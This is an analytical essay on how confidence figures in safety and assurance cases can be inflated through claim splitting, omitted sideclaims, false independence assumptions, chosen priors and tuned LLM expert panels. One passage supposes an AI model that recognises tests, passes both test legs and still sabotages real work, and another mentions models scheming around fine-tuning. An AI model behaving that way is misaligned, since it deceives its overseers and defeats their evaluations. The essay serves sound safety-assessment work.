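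A single claim can also be worded so that unfavourable evidence supports it. One method includes the question of whether there is information on the competence of the people who wrote the hazard log. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers who work independently and whose manager has documented their incompetence at length. They can get top marks because the manager's record counts as information on their competence.

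Another method uses a network that treats the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway built two imaginary systems from the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. The most severe failure is one of the rarest in the good system and the most common in the bad one. The network gives both systems the same safety rating, even though the expected harm is about a million times greater in the bad one.

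### Moving a doubt to where it costs less

Any argument over hazards depends on the completeness of the hazard list. In one published Bayesian network, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%. Their results fit a simple formula:

confidence = 90% × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list).

The 90% is confidence that the engineers eliminated the hazards they knew about. The 0.04 follows from other settings inside the network, and because of it, even complete certainty that the hazard list is incomplete lowers the confidence figure by less than four percentage points. The network's inventors called one of its probability tables "very arbitrary".

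Bloomfield and Rushby's method does much better here. They treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so the same 90% becomes 89.9% if confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. At 0.1% their rule gives 0.09%, though they say that assessors would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything. (They misquote the 0.1% as 0.01% and so report 0.009%.)

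This protection depends on the doubt being in the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the distinction between subclaims and sideclaims as one of method rather than logic, since a sideclaim could equally appear as an ordinary premise. Suppose the depot has 90% confidence that its engineers have dealt with every listed hazard, and 50% confidence that the list is complete. The drafter can put the second number in at least three places:

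| Where completeness appears | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| In a sideclaim | 0.90 × 0.50 | 45% |
| As one of two averaged subclaims | (0.90 + 0.50) ÷ 2 | 70% |
| In a background note outside the calculation | 0.90 | 90% |

The second and third versions both have precedents. Graydon and Holloway used the second in their ten-hazard example, following the averaging rule of the method they were testing. The X-ray example used the third, with completeness in a "context" box, which Goal Structuring Notation (a common way of drawing safety arguments) reserves for background. Graydon and Holloway object that completeness is a claim and belongs in the argument.

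An assessor who knows the rules of Assurance 2.0 could also object to the second version, because the averaging rule is for separate shares of the risk and completeness isn't one. But the rule is easy to misapply. Bloomfield and Rushby's own software testing example gets its 96% by averaging three subclaims that aren't separate shares of the risk either. Multiplying them would have given 88%.

### Leaving claims out

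Rules that multiply confidence give the drafter the opposite incentive from averages. Barrett and colleagues point out that, under the product and sum-of-doubts rules, any new claim with some doubt lowers the result. A case with more claims will therefore tend to score lower, even if the extra claims come only from greater thoroughness. For a small fragment with seven components, they found that reaching 95% would take about 99.3% confidence in each.

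Barrett and colleagues' example of taking a dangerous AI function out of service shows how much a drafter could raise the figure by leaving out sideclaims. The figures for detection, revision and removal each combine two invented inputs, one for the evidence and one for a sideclaim. The inputs for the evidence alone are 60%, 90% and 80%. Without the three sideclaims, the product of the three figures rises from 21.8% to 43.2%. One of the sideclaims is that tests of the emergency shutdown represent real conditions. Barrett and colleagues include a defeater that attacks this sideclaim, with evidence that people won't follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. If a drafter leaves the sideclaim out, the case contains less for that defeater to attack.

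Merging claims can also raise the figure. Graydon and Holloway tested a method that roughly multiplies confidence across hazards. They were sure that the engineers had dealt with four of 20 hazards, had "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about the other three. The method gave "very low" confidence in the system. A drafter who merges the 20 hazards into five and gives each a "very high" rating will get a higher result. A consistent assessor would have less confidence about a merged hazard than about each of its parts, but when the scale has only a few verbal labels, it is easy to give them all the same one.

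Assurance 2.0 also explicitly allows assessors to leave residual doubts out of the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby limit this by considering the number of doubts as well as their severity, so ten minor warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable, but not a hundred. They say people usually judge the limit qualitatively, and Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk of a residual doubt. At the depot, a drafter who persuades the assessor that the remaining doubt about the hazard analysis is negligible raises the figure from the earlier 72% to 90%.

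### Adjusting the result by hand

The optional adjustment factor is the most direct way to raise the figure, because it requires no change to the argument. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 also lets people override the calculated value for a step.

An argument made of many small, well-justified steps may deserve more confidence than one with a few large leaps, but the older rules give it a lower figure because it is longer. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested manual increases to correct for this. But small increases compound. A factor of 1.02 is hard to dispute at any one level, yet applying it at each of five levels raises 87% to 96%.

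A drafter can also raise the figure by leaving the adjustment factor at its default of 1. In the earlier example, this would have given 72% instead of 68.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a factor wherever "the developer or assessor considers it desirable", but a developer who wants approval will rarely choose one that lowers the figure. Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest restricting them or at least requiring a written justification.

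### Promising less

Weakening the top claim can have a larger effect than any of this. Take the assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and who has now seen 200 clean valve trials:

| Claim about the valve | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 18% |
| Fails less than once in 100 demands | 87% |
| Fails less than once in 50 demands | 98% |

The valve and the trials are the same in every row. If the regulator asks for 95% confidence and lets the owner choose the claim, the owner can pass by choosing the claim in the last row.

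Choosing the weaker claim is often legitimate. For this valve, "fails less than once in 50 demands" may be the strongest claim the evidence supports.

Some ways of weakening a claim are harder to notice than a change from 1,000 to 50. Part of the AI safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined was about whether a new kind of cyber attack would cause more than $1 billion of harm within seven days. They note that someone could object that this covers only monetary harm. Their checklist of common faults also includes a key word whose meaning changes between levels of the argument. In their example, "uplift" (the help an AI system gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the wording at the top suggests.

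### Whether a soundness check stops this

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply to Graydon and Holloway is that most of the counterexamples would be ruled out before anyone calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, examination by critics, and residual risks. A subclaim with 50% confidence would fail the assessment of logical soundness. A failed test would come up as a defeater, which the developers would have to deal with before the calculation.

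This is a good answer to the counterexamples as Graydon and Holloway wrote them, because many contain a premise that a careful assessor would reject. It works less well against a drafter who knows about the check. Barrett and colleagues explain that a case counts as sound only if each step that rests on evidence rather than strict logic passes "a predefined threshold of probability or credibility". The drafter therefore only needs to get the weakest claim past that threshold.

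Suppose assessors accept any claim with at least 80% confidence. The drafter gathers just enough evidence to move the freezing-weather claim from 50% to 80%. With one warm-weather claim at 95%, the average is 87.5%. If the warm-weather claim is split into ten, each at 95%, the average is 93.6%. The check has forced the drafter to improve the evidence, and has cut the gain from splitting from about 18 percentage points to six. But if the regulator's threshold is 90%, splitting still turns a rejection into an approval.

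Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this. They say that logical assessment cannot identify a subclaim that assessors accept as true but with less certainty than the others, and they rely on the probabilities to expose it. That works if the assessor reads the number next to every claim, but an assessor who sees only the 93.6% at the top cannot know about the 80%.

Most of the other ways to raise the figure don't involve an unsound step. Splitting a claim, shifting a weight or raising an adjustment factor leaves the logic as it was, and a weaker top claim is easier to defend than a strong one. Leaving out a sideclaim is riskier for the drafter, because the step may no longer follow. In Barrett and colleagues' shutdown example, the three time limits add up to a week only if there are no delays in between, so the argument needs a sideclaim that there are none. A reviewer can notice that gap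 by reading the argument, but would have to know something about the depot to notice a bypass pipe that the hazard analysis missed.

Assessors also come under pressure once approval depends on the figure. They must judge whether a claim is credible enough, or an objection small enough to ignore, and the developer now has a reason to contest every judgement that would prevent the figure from being calculated. Bloomfield and Rushby base their replies on how people should apply the method, and give no data on how often real assessors would reject a weak premise under this pressure.

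## Several lines of argument and the assumption that they are independent

The product of doubts gives the highest figures of any propagation rule, because it treats each new leg as another chance to catch what the others missed. Two legs at 90% confidence give a combined 99%, and a third at 90% gives 99.9%. A drafter who needs a higher figure can therefore add a leg. This is often good engineering too, since a second line of argument can guard against mistakes in the first. But the figure is right only if the legs fail independently, which is hard to establish.

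### Why a second leg should help

Safety engineers have used such arguments for decades. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. One leg of its safety case concerned the quality of the development process, and the other the analysis and testing of the finished software. A British defence standard suggested pairing a logical proof with statistical testing. Sometimes the legs differ only in the people involved, as when two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other.

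More evidence of the same kind eventually stops helping. Suppose engineers test a protection system with 4,603 simulated demands and it never fails. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the simulated demands resemble real ones. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More simulated demands can reduce only the original 1%. A second line of argument can bring total doubt below 1% if it doesn't need the same assumption.

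Bloomfield and Littlewood work out the benefit for two statistical legs. In each leg, the evidence leaves 10% doubt even if the assumption behind it is true, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. They cautiously count the claim as false when no leg has a true assumption. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. The value of the second leg depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

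| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Multiplying the doubts of two 81% legs gives 96.4%, higher than any row of the table. The table's figures are lower because they rest on another cautious assumption, that two valid legs support the claim no better than one. If two valid legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

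Multiplying the doubts does match Bloomfield and Littlewood's result for one mixed pair. A statistical leg at 81% confidence and a proof at 90% together give 98.1%, if their assumptions are independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that they would be. Engineers who discover that their tests misrepresented real use have learned that they don't understand the system very well, so they should also worry about the specification behind the proof.

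### Testing and verification in one model

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network for two arguments supporting the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first argument rests on 4,602 tests in which a test oracle detected no failures, and the second on verification, a check that the system matches its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their similar software example partly from this work.

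Littlewood and Wright again made the cautious assumptions that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. In their main example, even verification against a correct specification rejects 10% of perfect systems and passes 10% of imperfect ones. The assessor is 80% confident in the specification and 80% in the oracle. If mistakes in the two were independent, there would be a 4% chance that both were wrong. The example sets this chance at 10%, because a bad specification tends to produce a bad oracle.

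The table shows the remaining doubt. The first row is Littlewood and Wright's result, and the second uses their formula with 4% instead of 10%.

| Specification and oracle | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs | Product of the two doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong 10% of the time | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Both wrong 4% of the time (independent) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

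In the first row, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%. Multiplying the doubts would give 99.1% confidence, but the model gives 93.8%.

In the second row the mistakes are independent, yet the doubt is still four times what the product gives. Most of this gap arises because the product counts the assessor's initial confidence twice. The assessor was about 79% confident in the claim before seeing any evidence, and the figure for each leg already includes that confidence.

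In a simpler example, 800 of 1,000 systems are good and 200 are bad. All the good systems pass a test, and so do 89 of the bad ones, which leaves 10% doubt that a system that passes is good. A second, unrelated test has the same pass rates. About 40 bad systems pass both tests, along with the 800 good ones, so the doubt after two passes is 4.7%. Multiplying the 10% doubts from the two tests would give 1%. An assessor can therefore be right that two tests are unrelated and still be too confident. Bloomfield and Rushby's leaves are open to this error, because confidence in a leaf includes whatever the assessor believed before seeing the evidence.

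Littlewood and Wright also give an example with a much larger benefit, in which two legs with 12% doubt each combine to leave 4.5%. They describe the mistakes in specification and oracle as positively related, with a covariance of 0.075 (covariance measures how far two things tend to happen together). But in their printed probabilities both are wrong 10% of the time, whereas independence would make it 17.5%. The covariance is therefore −0.075, which means each mistake is less likely when the other is present. The large benefit came from this favourable dependence. With the positive covariance that the text describes, the same formula leaves 9.1% doubt.

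Engineers can try to create this favourable dependence by choosing a second leg that is strong where the first is weak. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be possible, because people might understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of systems. They expect that each leg would then need more evidence to reach the same confidence, because it could assume less.

### When good news lowers confidence

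A protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant, is at least as reliable as its better channel. Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second line of argument can sometimes reduce confidence, although they had expected arguments to behave similarly to channels. In one example, the assessor begins with 80% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Together they raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

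This happens because the assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct but also believes that fewer than 1% of systems are perfect. Verification against a correct specification should catch nearly all the imperfect systems, so only about 0.85% of systems will pass, whereas all of them pass if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification usually comes with a bad oracle, which would also explain the clean tests.

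A single line of argument can even lower confidence in the claim it is meant to support. With other inputs, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run without failures makes it more likely that the test oracle is missing them.

These counterexamples came from a numerical search, and Littlewood and Wright say that some of the inputs look unlikely as the beliefs of real experts. They take no position on whether such reversals happen in practice, but their examples show that an assessor who reasons consistently can lose confidence after good news. The product of doubts can never give that result, because every added leg with any confidence raises the figure, unless a weak sideclaim lowers it again. The calculation therefore can't reflect any suspicion of the oracle that a perfect test record might warrant.

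### How much dependence inflates the figure

In the earlier example of software with no unreachable code, testing left 5% doubt and static analysis left 10%. Together they leave 0.5% doubt if their failures are independent, but 5% if static analysis fails whenever testing does, so wrongly assuming independence in that case would understate the doubt by a factor of ten.

Correlation describes the cases in between. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and rises as they increasingly happen together. The doubt left by both legs is

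joint doubt = d₁d₂ + ρ × √(d₁(1 − d₁) × d₂(1 − d₂)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the separate doubts and ρ is the correlation. This is the usual definition of correlation, rearranged. The second term is the covariance, which Littlewood and Wright use to link the specification and the oracle.

| Correlation | Joint doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
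| 0.5 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these doubts) | 5% | 95% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes the doubt five times the figure the rule gives. If a regulator requires 99% confidence, a correlation of 0.08 is enough to turn a pass into a failure, and nobody could estimate a correlation that precisely from a single safety case. Underestimated correlation between mortgage defaults inflated credit ratings before 2008 in much the same way.

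If two legs are wrongly assumed to be independent, the true doubt can exceed the reported doubt, and by a larger factor when the legs are stronger. With two legs at 90%, the true doubt can be up to ten times the reported doubt, and with two legs at 99%, up to 100 times. This factor matters because safety decisions often depend on how small the doubt is. Bloomfield and Rushby say that there is more opportunity for independence to fail when confidence in the legs is low, which is true when the error is measured in percentage points, as their example of two legs at 49% shows.

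### A shared assumption sets a ceiling

Suppose the fuel depot's owner supports the sensor subclaim with three legs: bench tests, the maker's records from other depots, and an engineering analysis of the design. Each leg has 10% doubt. All three depend on the fuel being clean, and there is a 2% chance that the fuel at this depot will leave sludge on the sensor. If it does, none of the legs supports the subclaim.

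The product of doubts gives 0.1³, or 0.1%, and so reports 99.9% confidence. To find the correct figure, split each leg's doubt into the shared 2% and a part of its own. If the fuel is clean, a leg fails with probability u = (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%. With n legs that are otherwise independent, the doubt is

0.02 + 0.98 × uⁿ.

| Number of legs | Product of doubts reports | Confidence with the shared assumption |
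|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 98.0% |

With three legs, the doubt is about 20 times what the rule gives. Adding more legs cannot raise confidence above 98%, because they all fail if the fuel is dirty. Yet the correlation between any two legs is about 0.18, which many people would probably call low.

The second leg was supposed to remove this kind of limit, but it does so only if it avoids the assumption that limits the first. A drafter trying to raise the confidence figure has no reason to look for such a leg. Another analysis that assumes clean fuel raises the figure as much as one that doesn't, and it usually takes less effort because the engineers have already done most of the work. Sending a fuel sample to a laboratory would be the most useful step for the owner, but if the assessor already treats the three legs as independent,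 a clean result would hardly change the reported figure.

### What the independence sideclaim does

Bloomfield and Rushby make independence a sideclaim, so assessors can see the assumption, which is better than hiding it inside a formula. The drafter can support the sideclaim with its own argument or leave it as an explicit assumption, and a critic can challenge it with a defeater. The problem is how the sideclaim enters the calculation.

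Multiplying gives no credit to dependent legs, which is why 90% confidence in independence took the figure for testing and static analysis below the 95% from testing alone. But dependent legs are still evidence. If independence fails, the assessor could fall back on the stronger leg, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby's maximum rule does, and average over the two possibilities:

0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%.

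The next table compares the two calculations.

| Stated confidence in independence | Multiplying | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.50% | 99.50% |
| 96% | 95.52% | 99.32% |
| 90% | 89.55% | 99.05% |
| 50% | 49.75% | 97.25% |
| Second leg left out | 95% | 95% |

If the combined confidence from both legs is multiplied by the stated confidence in their independence, a drafter who needs 95% will fall short by admitting a one-in-ten chance that the legs are dependent. The drafter can pass by stating 96% confidence in independence instead of 90%, and few reviewers could show that 96% is wrong. The drafter can also pass by leaving out static analysis, although the assessor then knows less about the software. Including this second leg raises the overall figure only if the stated confidence in independence is above 95.5%.

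The rule therefore penalises drafters who disclose dependence. The drafter is often the person who knows that one contractor did both analyses, or that both relied on the same test equipment. Reporting this can lower the confidence figure by nearly ten percentage points, and there is no penalty for omitting it unless somebody finds out. With the same evidence, a careless drafter will get a higher figure than an honest one.

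Averaging removes most of the penalty, and it is the better calculation if the 95% is right, but that is doubtful. When engineers learn that two legs share a weakness, they often have reason to trust both less, so the fallback figure may need to be lower. Averaging also makes the sideclaim matter very little, because even an assessor who thinks independence no more likely than not gets 97.25%. Assessors therefore have little reason to investigate whether the legs are independent.

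Dependence comes in degrees, but both calculations treat independence as either present or absent. Hardly any two legs have a correlation of exactly zero, so the sideclaim is almost certainly false if taken literally, and multiplying by a realistic confidence in it would give a figure near zero. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for legs that are "adequately" diverse and independent, but a drafter and an assessor can easily disagree about what is adequate. A useful sideclaim would state a limit, such as a correlation below 0.1, which the calculation would use in place of zero.

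Bloomfield and Rushby have two other suggestions. Assessors who don't know how the legs are related can recalculate under different assumptions and investigate further if the result changes much. Engineers can also develop a theory for a particular combination of evidence. For example, a certain kind of thorough unit testing is known to detect some classes of fault, and a theory might establish that a particular static analysis detects others. This takes far more work than asserting that the legs are independent, but it would replace a guess with knowledge of what each leg misses.

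### How independent separate work turns out to be

A safety case usually has only one pair of legs for a claim about one system, so nobody can count how often such legs fail together. The closest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The reliability expected from this method depends on the programs failing on different inputs, much as the product of doubts depends on the legs failing in different scenarios.

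Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before being run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent.

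On two of the tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which was not true at the task's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

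Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that reliability might be lower than the independence assumption predicts, without dismissing the technique.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability the most critical systems need, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. An independence sideclaim with no supporting argument relies on the same kind of subjective judgement.

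AI systems have made separate versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. If these programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 115 of the next million tests, but this happened on 429. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

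Having several versions still helped. Over the million tests, single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently at the same rates would have expected the average group to fail less than once, hundreds of times less often than it did.

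Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

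These experiments concern code, and errors in safety arguments could be more or less correlated. But people who write separate legs share some of the things that made the programs fail together, such as one specification, similar training and the same hard parts of the problem. Diversity has also fallen short where there was much more of it. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research on physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light over more than a century. Many groups made and checked these measurements, yet the community remained overconfident about their accuracy.

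The same arithmetic applies to safety techniques for AI. Suppose a developer claims that a model won't sabotage its users' work, and supports the claim with two legs, a set of automated tests and a team of people who tried to provoke sabotage and failed. Both legs assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If the model can recognise a test, it could pass both and still sabotage real work. If the developer has 90% confidence in that shared assumption, further tests of either kind could not justify much more than 90% confidence in the claim, unless there were other reasons to trust the model. But the confidence calculated by multiplying the doubts together would rise with every test.

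## Where the starting probabilities come from

The result of a propagation rule depends on the numbers entered for the leaves, however carefully an assessor applies the rule. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not describe how to obtain these numbers and leaves that to experts in each field. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the leaf values in real safety cases with what later happened. The evidence on their accuracy therefore comes from psychology and forecasting, and any further claims about it are inferences.

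### Records and judgement

For some leaves, the starting probability can come mostly from failure records. An assessor at the fuel depot could start from how often the same type of valve has failed elsewhere, then adjust that rate using the 200 local trials.

Records mislead when the worst cases are missing from them. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that had returned from missions. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine only 1.11, but the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. A valve maker's records would have a similar gap if depots that had a serious overflow changed supplier and never reported it.

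Many leaf claims have no records behind them. To assign a probability to the earlier claim that an AI developer would take its system offline within a day, for example, someone has to forecast whether executives would switch off a product that earns money.

People are often bad at estimating such numbers. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that the average answer is 85%. They think people are expressing how strongly the test points towards the disease, which is sensible to track but differs from the probability of having it. An assessor who does the same with a leaf will enter far too high a number whenever the claim was unlikely to begin with.

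Expertise in the subject may not help much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some specialists in risks such as pandemics and AI, and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives little information about whether either group's 95% estimates came true 95% of the time.

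Very high probabilities are especially hard to check, including the 99.3% that each of Barrett and colleagues' seven components needed for 95% overall. An expert whose "99.3%" claims are true only 98% of the time has a 40% chance of getting at most one wrong on 100 test questions, which would look consistent with the stated 99.3%. But seven components at 98% multiply to only 87% overall, which is below the required 95%.

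### Experts with a stake

The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts, whereas a developer's staff usually gain from a high number. Barrett and colleagues call this a risk of motivated reasoning, in which people set out to reach a particular conclusion. Confirmation bias, for example, could lead a developer to test a model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it.

Barrett and colleagues expect the challengers they recommend to correct this bias. But when a developer supplies the first estimate for a leaf, critics may stay too close to it, an effect known as anchoring. A critic who would have said 80% unprompted may only lower the developer's 95% to 92%. The size of this effect in safety cases is unknown.

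### How much the evidence adds

Confidence in a leaf combines what the assessor believed beforehand (the prior) with what the evidence adds, to give an updated probability (the posterior). The likelihood ratio measures the contribution of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence given the claim) ÷ P(evidence given that the claim is false).

If a sound valve always passes a set of trials and a faulty one passes one time in 20, the ratio for a pass is 20. If both always pass, the ratio is 1 and the trials are worthless as evidence. The updating rule is simplest in odds, where 80% confidence is odds of 4 to 1:

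odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The table shows four ways to arrive at 95% confidence in the depot's valve, if a sound valve always passes the trials.

| Confidence before the trials | Likelihood ratio needed | Share of faulty valves that could pass the same trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 5% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 21% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 94% | 1.2 | 82% |

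In the last row, nearly all of the 95% confidence comes from the prior, because most faulty valves would pass the trials that appear to support it. The leaf has the same value in every row, and the propagation rules use only that value.

There is nothing wrong with a high prior that rests on good evidence about the design. The trouble is that the drafter often proposes the prior, and both 80% and 94% may sound reasonable for a valve with a good reputation. With the weak trials from the last row, a prior of 80% would give only 83%. Choosing the higher prior therefore adds 12 percentage points without any new evidence. The drafter can also count evidence twice. If a design review has already raised the prior to 80%, and the drafter then cites the same review as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, confidence rises to 92%. (Conservative Bayesian inference, a safeguard discussed later,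 reduces the dependence on the prior.)

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that high confidence may depend little on the evidence, so they ask assessors to weigh the evidence separately as part of the soundness check. One measure is confidence after seeing the evidence minus confidence before, which is 45 points in the first row of the table and one point in the last. Another is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which they trace to wartime codebreaking by Good and Turing. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much weight is enough.

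The measures can also disagree. Evidence that moves confidence from 50% to 80% adds 30 percentage points, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Evidence that moves it from 95% to 99.5% adds only 4.5 points, but its likelihood ratio is above 10. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this because assessors consider a different question with each measure, and they expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong. When evidence is borderline, a drafter who can choose the measure can choose one that the evidence passes. Bloomfield and Rushby do avoid some measures because irrelevant evidence can shift them.

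They also derive a rule for what to collect next. New evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given only the earlier evidence, but likely if the claim is true. Suppose an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then sees 200 clean trials. The assessor would now put the probability that the next 20 are clean at 91%. If those 20 are clean, confidence that the valve fails less than once in 100 demands rises only from 87% to 89%.

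### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues looked for a more transparent and repeatable way to set leaf values. They started from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 simulated ones, all generated with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 50 simulated experts shared 40 roles, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics".

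Each simulated expert read a description of a possible event and estimated its probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise the experts saw a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters on Metaculus and was better calibrated on these questions: its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. However, good calibration does not require much skill. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely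 ones.

Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on each of eight defeaters from the AI safety case they were assessing. The panel gave seven of the defeaters probabilities of 62–73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that models scheme to get round fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was only four to seven percentage points.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because one model played all 50 experts. Suppose each expert is typically wrong by 20 points and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. The average of all 50 is still typically wrong by about 14 points, but would be wrong by less than three if the errors were independent. Another run would repeat the shared error. The weighting has a similar flaw, since it favours an expert who gives the same wrong answer in every round. Disagreement did carry some information in the test,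 where questions with more varied answers were somewhat more likely to be answered wrongly, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The panel's results are now mainly of historical interest. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses up to May, found that choosing a current frontier model mattered most. Two small Metaculus experiments with multiple personas found little or no improvement, which casts doubt on the panel's most distinctive feature.

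Professional forecasters were still ahead in those analyses, but on ordinary forecasting questions the best AI systems now equal or beat the best people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. That objection does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems forecast the same events. AI systems took first, second and fifth place there in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

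Leaf values differ from ordinary forecasts partly because a likelihood ratio requires someone to answer a conditional question about how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

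Leaves also have no market price. Forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions are given the current price, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters had beaten it after correction for multiple tests.

Extreme values are a further difficulty. A safety case may need leaf values of 99% or more, but many successful bot makers cap their forecasts, probably because one very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains.

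### Choosing settings until the number suits

Anyone who uses such a panel has to make choices, and each could raise a leaf value. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Choice | How a drafter could use it |
|---|---|
| Roles | Appoint more business strategists and fewer security specialists |
| Prompt | Ask how likely the claim is to hold, without first asking how it could fail |
| Evidence shown | Leave out a report that staff ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure |
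| Temperature (how much the model's answers vary) | Lower it, so that the experts agree and the result looks firmer |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the round with the highest average |
| Number of reruns | Run the panel many times and report the best result |

Barrett and colleagues found similar results over a range of high temperatures, so the temperature setting may offer less room for manipulation than the others. They also say that a prompt could include "some or all" of the evidence for a claim, which gives the drafter a lot of discretion.

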